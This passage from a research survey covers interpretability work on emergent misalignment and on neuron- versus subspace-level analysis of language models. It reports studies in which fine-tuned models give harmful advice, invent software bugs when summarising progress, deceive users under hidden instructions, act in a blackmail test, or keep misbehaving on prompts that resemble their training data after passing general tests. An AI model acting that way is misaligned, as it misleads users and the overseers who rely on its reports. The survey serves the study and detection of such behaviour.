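| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine questions, and in the medical model, replacing random heads accounts for a third of the reduction. All three datasets consist of advice, so the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that convergence depends on format. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that different narrow tasks also change a model's weights in similar directions, and that models interpolated between two such fine-tunes remain harmful.

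### Structure that exists before fine-tuning

A direction extracted from a misaligned model could be a by-product of the misbehaviour rather than a cause. Nadaf avoided this problem by choosing a subspace before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen 2.5 14B on the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf used such differences to obtain a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. The four subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would, and about 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style.

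| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. The model seems to need the subspace to learn the misbehaviour, but can then produce much of it without the subspace. Another possible explanation is that removing the subspace after training is a weaker intervention.

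The perfect result during training is hard to interpret because the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Nadaf concedes that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. The random subspace had the right number of dimensions, but it probably carried less of the activation. This evidence all comes from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace could come from pretraining or post-training.

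Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. Activations from both the pretrained model and the assistant could predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning.

### Misalignment, a character or something broader

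Wang and colleagues think that models learn many characters from their pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the fine-tuned model does too. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in the models' written reasoning.

One evil character can't account for everything, because different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour and no fine-tuned model had the same mixture as any single latent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that most of the features with the largest changes in misaligned models had no apparent connection to alignment. Among those with a clear meaning, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger, while features for refusal,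 empathetic language and the assistant's identity became weaker. This looks more like a departure from the assistant's usual character than like malice. The unpopular tastes fit that reading, since liking recorder solos is harmless, yet their direction was very close to the one for bad medical advice. The shared chat format could explain some of that similarity.

Li and colleagues reject the character explanation. In their fine-tuned models, answers were less evil the further the prompt's activation in the original model lay from the average for the training data (an average correlation of −0.73). They argue that a general evil character would not depend on the training data in this way. When they told the original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it varied from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma 3. In Olmo, then, the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.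 A character learned from medical advice might also appear more readily in conversations that resemble medical advice. The result therefore counts against a complete switch to an evil character, but not against characters in general.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose an explanation that doesn't involve a character. Directions in superposition overlap, so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. Suppose fine-tuning adds 2 units along the direction for bad medical advice, and the readout vector for some harmful feature has a dot product of 0.3 with that direction. The reading for the harmful feature then rises by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the interference described in section 1. This could explain how misbehaviour spreads, but not why so many of the strengthened features concern characters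 and sarcasm. Both explanations could be right if features for related behaviours lie close together.

The phenomenon may also be less stable than these explanations imply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in response length. It also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

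### Reward in a neutral maze

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes an attempt to study reward without the moral associations that insecure code and bad advice already have. The researchers trained several models in an emoji maze where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. The vectors they extracted for rewarded and punished moves pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector promoted words for failure and impossibility. Steering with it outside the maze made models describe themselves negatively, refuse requests, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

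Steering had the same effects in models without any maze training, so the training seems to have connected the maze to an axis that already existed. The researchers interpret the axis as functional welfare, an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that models experience anything. "Success and failure" would be a more modest name for the axis, especially since it also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to maths questions. The effects largely persisted when the models learned the maze from examples instead of from rewards, so the axis does not depend on reward as such.

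### What post-training does to the J-space

Post-training changes a model much more broadly than these experiments do, and developers don't design the resulting internal changes either. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared an assistant with its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and says the pain is gone. The table shows the J-lens readout at the word "is" in that sentence, before the user has made any request.

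| Dose in the prompt | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg (standard) | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8,000 mg (dangerous) | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

Both models wrote similar replies, but the base model usually didn't represent such reactions until its reply began. The researchers found the same difference in nine prompts where the user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highly during both models' replies, but during the user's message they appeared more strongly in the assistant's readout. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a base model has to predict the user's next word, while an assistant doesn't, so it can use those activations to prepare its reply.

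A J-lens direction can therefore stay linked to the same word while its role changes. For example, the direction for "dangerous" may mostly reflect the text's topic in a base model, but in the assistant it can also reflect a judgement that the text doesn't contain.

The assistant's readout also contained apparent comments on its own behaviour, which were rare or absent in the base model's:

- When the assistant played a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared at the token that marks the start of its reply. They did not appear when it answered as Claude.
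- The researchers started the assistant's reply with a choice it had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. "BUT" appeared right after the choice, although the assistant went on to defend that choice 88% of the time.
- When told not to think about something while copying a sentence, the assistant usually failed, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model.

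These are only readouts, and the researchers did not test whether removing "BUT" or "damn" changes anything. They consider "damn" the most speculative case because it could be a response to the instruction itself rather than to the failure to follow it.

### Training on reflections that nobody requests

If a model reasons with concepts that it could put into words, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

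1. Run the model on 10,000 tasks and stop each run at a random turn.
2. Add a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection based on 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then delete the principles from the text.
4. Train the model to write the reflection, without training it on anything it did in the task.

Neither of the two tests that followed included a request for a reflection. One used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to summarise its progress. The other gave the model 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, such as a legal assistant told to overstate risks. A language model graded each reply from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

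Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the readout after training. For each test, the researchers collected the words about ethics and reflection that had increased most and ablated their J-lens directions. There were 176 such words for the invented bugs and 63 for the deceptive roles.

| | Invented bugs | Deceptive roles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
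| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, with ablation | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, with ablation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the invented bugs, ablation reversed most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on these directions. On the deceptive roles, ablation raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.05 to 0.23, which seems to undo just over half of the gain. But it also raised the untrained model's score, to 0.48, so part of the trained model's increase may have nothing to do with the training. With both models ablated, the trained model's score is still 0.25 lower, compared with 0.33 lower before ablation, so by this measure the ablated concepts explain only about a quarter of the improvement.

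Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest depends on J-space concepts missing from their list, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture, but they did not identify either. The ablation may also have worked partly by making certain replies harder to write, as in the blackmail test in section 9. Most of the gain on the deceptive roles came from replies that refused the instruction and told the user about it, and such replies are harder to write without words such as "honest" or "transparent".

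Another possible explanation is that training on ethical text makes a model more honest in general, without involving the J-space, just as training on bad advice makes it worse in general. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice, and about a hundred examples nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Researchers could test this explanation by attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks. If honesty improved as much, the improvement would not require a link between a particular situation and what the model would say about it.

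### Traces of narrow training

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces that make a model unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five tokens, they computed

δ = average over texts of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

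For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, converting δ into words gave "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista, the model gave investment tips. An AI auditor that saw such results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, after asking each at most five questions. Without these results, it identified the purpose for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

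The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along δ with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on unrelated text in two of them. As a control, they used differences between two real activations, which is stricter than random vectors (section 1).

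Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, which supports Nanda's warning in section 9 that model organisms may be easier to interpret than ordinary models. Nanda also advised this study. Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes model organisms more realistic. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, but it also made Llama 3.2 1B worse at learning the false facts that the researchers wanted to implant.

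Six of the 33 models were emergently misaligned, so the traces also matter for the directions discussed above. If a model represents "investments" on every text, the difference between its activations and the original model's will reflect the subject of its training as well as any change in character. Comparing good and bad answers within one model should cancel much of this constant difference.

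### Why emergent directions are hard to label

A label that fits before training may not fit afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on pretraining text and applied it to fine-tuned models, which works only if the directions keep roughly the same meaning. They expect this to hold for brief fine-tuning but say longer training might need other tools. A label can also cover different things within one model. In section 9, "fictional" was a sign that Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test, but the same word appears when the model plays a character.

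Removing a direction may also leave the model with other ways to produce the same behaviour. In one attempt that Nadaf describes, training penalised a character trait's direction, and the model then represented the trait along other directions. In another, training penalised SAE latents, and misalignment returned on the second pass through the data. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The remaining misbehaviour can also be hard to detect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) discusses models that, after further harmless training, pass general tests but still misbehave on prompts that resemble their original training data.

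Researchers usually name a direction after they have seen its effects. Wang and colleagues first selected latents that caused misalignment and then looked for a description, so the "toxic persona" latent's effect on misalignment can't also count as evidence for its name. New predictions can provide that evidence. The latent's activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models showed no misalignment on the test questions until the share was between 25% and 75%. This makes the latent useful as an early warning, but a latent for "unlike the assistant" could have given the same warning. Steering is slightly better for distinguishing the two names. It produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which fits a criminal character better than a general tendency to give bad answers.

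## Whether subspaces, regions or neurons are the right unit

A direction can also be hard to label because researchers have divided the model's activation space along the wrong directions. Suppose one direction has the value 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and another, at right angles to it, has the value 1 when the text is a question and 0 otherwise. The direction halfway between them responds equally to French statements and English questions, and twice as strongly to French questions. No short label fits it, although the two features it combines are simple. Some of the unexplained directions in the residual stream may be mixtures like this one.

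In late 2026, several researchers argued for going back to neurons, the internal units of the feed-forward networks. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before applying it would change the result. Neurons are therefore not arbitrary units in the way the residual stream's coordinates are (section 1).

### The case that neurons are already clean

Most researchers had given up on neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. The most famous example, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons represents unrelated features with the same ones. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented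 as a working hypothesis.

Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller versions instead had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds.

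For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B. It treats the positive and negative values of a neuron as separate "poles", since they can have different roles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the increase doesn't show how much more interpretable neurons are in newer models.

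Cammarata argues that much of the remaining disorder comes from neurons that grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic.

But the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold for weak responses. People are good at finding links between loosely related texts, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the same audit of random directions.

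### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The study of a neuron usually starts with the texts that activate it. But a neuron also has a fixed effect on the residual stream. In many current models, its activation and its contribution to the stream are

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

contribution = a × w

where x is the network's input and g, u and w are vectors that training sets. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g acts as a gate. If g·x = 2 and u·x = −1.5, then a is about −2.6, and the neuron adds a vector pointing along −w. If g·x = −4 instead, a is only about 0.1. The strength and sign depend on the text, but the contribution always lies on the line through w.

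Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, read these output vectors with the J-lens. One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is active in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention John. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and a researcher who read w would get the wrong answer.

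Shone and Dunlap then asked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. They sampled cases, compared the output with the context, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They found that this happened in at most about 1% of cases.

This figure counts individual cases, while Cammarata counts poles across many texts. A neuron that adds one concept in one text and a different one in another, for instance by changing sign, would not count as adding two at once, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The figure also relies on the J-lens, which could miss a second concept that has no one-token name.

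They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is evidence against the worry that every layer encodes information in its own way. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

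In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons caused each strong activation in Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and which later neurons used it. They then group activations with similar causes and uses into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

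### Subspaces that vary independently

Other researchers keep subspaces as the unit but look for them differently. Huang and Hahn, whose division of GPT-2 is discussed in sections 1 and 4, start from features that exclude each other. For example, the sum of two digits can't be both 5 and 6. Because such features never occur together, a model can store them in overlapping directions with little interference, but features that often occur together need more separation. Each group of mutually exclusive features should therefore have its own subspace, at right angles to the others. The subspace then works like a variable whose possible values are the features.

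Their method, neighbour distance minimization, needs no labels. It learns a rotation R of the activations and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. The objective is

minimise over R: average over n of Σₛ distance(block s of Rhₙ, its nearest neighbour)

where the nearest neighbour is the closest value of the same block in any other activation.

This works because a wrong division makes the distances between neighboring points much larger. If a block contains one group of mutually exclusive features, its values lie on a few lines, and ten thousand points along a line of length one are about 1/10,000 apart. If the block instead mixes parts of two independent groups, its values fill a plane, and ten thousand points in a unit square are about 1/100 apart.

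The method also has to find the number and sizes of the blocks. It starts with small, equal blocks and regularly measures how much information they share. If two blocks share too much, it merges them and continues training. This produces subspaces that are as independent as possible, which is useful even if real features don't form neat groups.

To compare this with SAEs, Huang and Hahn clustered SAE latents into subspaces and repeated the patching test from section 1, which measures how concentrated the effect is. The SAE clusters averaged 0.56, compared with 0.71 for Huang and Hahn's method, but scored higher on two of the five pieces of information before any adjustment for the subspaces' size or variance. SAEs aren't trained to form clusters, so a better way of grouping latents might close some of the gap. The stream's original coordinates did no better than a random division, as one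 would expect if those coordinates are arbitrary.

### Regions with their own directions

Huang and Hahn's subspaces are the same for every text. Shafran and colleagues let the relevant directions depend on where in activation space the model is. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes an activation as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that matter there, z is the position along those directions, and ε is noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covers fiction and film genres, and its local directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories. Another region is centred on the word "National", with local directions for sports leagues and committees.

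Each region is a Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre. Training minimises

−log Σₖ πₖ N(h | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

averaged over real activations, where πₖ is the share of activations in region k and Ψ is the size of the noise. In other words, it moves and stretches the clouds until real activations become as probable as possible. An SAE tries to rebuild each activation from few parts, whereas this method tries to describe where activations occur.

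A concept can cover several neighbouring regions. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Groups of neighbouring regions are therefore suited to the curved concepts that SAEs break into pieces (section 2). But regions also split these concepts, so a researcher still has to work out which ones belong together.

The main comparison with SAEs measures how much of a reconstruction people can interpret. Shafran and colleagues add up the lengths of the interpretable parts and divide by the total length of all the parts. The regions scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. But a reconstruction from one region has only two parts, the centre and the local offset. If their lengths are 9 and 3 and only the centre is interpretable, the score is already 0.75. The judging also differed. For the offset, graduate students checked whether nearby activations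 shared a theme that distant ones lacked. For SAEs, a language model checked whether each latent's published description fitted the text, so a poor description would count against a good latent. Despite these differences, the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real.

### How much each division covers

The contributions of all the neurons add up exactly to what the feed-forward network writes, so there is no leftover like SAE error. But they don't cover the token's starting vector or what attention writes to the residual stream. Neighbour distance minimization covers the whole activation, because it only rotates the space and divides it up. Whatever regions miss goes into the term ε, which the score of 0.96 doesn't include.

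Complete coverage isn't much use if an explanation has to include every neuron. Tigges and colleagues therefore tested how many neurons matter on each token. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

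In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. One expert in Goodfire's model processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting this shared expert raised the proportion of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% with a more efficient choice of neurons. In models without experts, larger versions needed more neurons but a smaller proportion of their total.

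| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Nobody can read descriptions of all those 286,000 neurons to understand one token, even if each description is clear. The group also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. They haven't tested this in Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token.

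Explaining a single behaviour can take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. They also report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, which removes one of the usual reasons for training an SAE.

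### Whether descriptions predict new inputs

A description is only useful if it predicts something its author hadn't already seen. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and another model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, this test is easy because random text is rarely about Colorado. A passage about Utah would be a better test. On a similar test of SAE latents, dictionaries with partly random weights did almost as well as trained ones (section 2).

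The other two tests are harder. In one, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair. In the other, they used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore generalise beyond the texts they came from, at least for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that strong activations have most of the effect, but they are also the easiest to describe.

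testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire, asks for tests on stranger inputs: gibberish, tokens that make models malfunction, attempts to get around safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A model's behaviour on ordinary text is often predictable from the prompt alone, so a description has to improve on that to be informative. Safety researchers care most about cases where the prompt is a poor guide.

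Shafran and colleagues tested their descriptions by checking whether moving an activation towards a region's centre made the model write about the described theme. This tests whether a description predicts the model's output, whereas Goodfire's tests mostly check whether it predicts when a unit will be active. Huang and Hahn's patching scores measure whether information is concentrated in a subspace, not whether a written label for that subspace is right.

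### Whether interventions work

Patching gives the most direct comparison between regions and SAEs. One benchmark tests whether patching part of an activation can change a single fact, such as the continent a city is in, without changing others. Shafran and colleagues used a supervised procedure to choose which parts to patch, as the benchmark does for SAEs. The table gives accuracy on Gemma 2 2B for regions, SAEs and distributed alignment search (DAS), the method from section 4 that trains directions for each task.

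| Information to change | SAE latents | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |

The region centres alone did as well on the first three rows but fell to 39% on the last. An activation's region is apparently enough to identify a continent, while the position of an answer depends on the local directions.

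Moving an activation towards a region's centre also steered better than adding an SAE latent in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score in Gemma 2 2B. This method replaces the activation h with (1 − α)h + αμ, where μ is the region's centre, so it removes some of the original activation as it adds the new theme. The test prompt was only "I think that", which gave the method little content to remove, and a longer prompt might give a different result. Telling the model what to write about beat every unsupervised method.

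Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Arora and colleagues studied a reasoning task in which a model names the capital of the state that a city is in. The model first has to identify the state, and they found small sets of neurons for this step. Steering those neurons changed the answer.

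Huang and Hahn's evidence from a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, is narrower. They found separate subspaces for using information from the prompt and for using facts learned in training.

Even so, a unit's meaning may change with its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task, but adding them together steered the model towards an unrelated task. Because the vectors were trained to have these effects, they may exploit pathways that a model doesn't normally use, like some of the directions in section 4. They still show that a label tested at one strength may fail at another, for a neuron's output vector as much as for any other direction.

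### What remains of superposition

There is also evidence for superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Anthropic's interpretability team in Transformer Circuits Thread, treats neurons as polysemantic and looks for the interference that superposition should cause. The team trained a one-layer model and calculated how strongly each input token affects each output token through the residual stream.

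The token "IN" had its strongest positive connection to "utions", which never follows it in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. The team attributes this to the model having 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions in its stream, which prevents it from setting every connection separately. Such useless connections were common. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01.

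The "IN" example doesn't contradict the claim that neurons are clean, because that connection runs from the input token to the output without passing through a neuron. The team does disagree with Goodfire in saying that weights are generally easier to read between learned features than between neurons. But the team's model has 2.9 million parameters, and Cammarata's claims concern models at least 10,000 times larger.

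In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) currently believes that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is needed more in the residual stream, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the extra superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

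If Linsefors is right, clean neurons wouldn't remove the need to study subspaces, since the residual stream would still hold overlapping features. But clean neurons could help explain where a subspace gets its contents. For the Chinese phrases in Qwen (section 7), a researcher could list the neurons whose output vectors promote "what does this mean", see which texts activate those neurons, and switch the neurons off together. If the phrases stayed in the readout, attention heads or other neurons must be writing them. If the phrases disappeared and Qwen still recognised puns, they would probably be a side effect.
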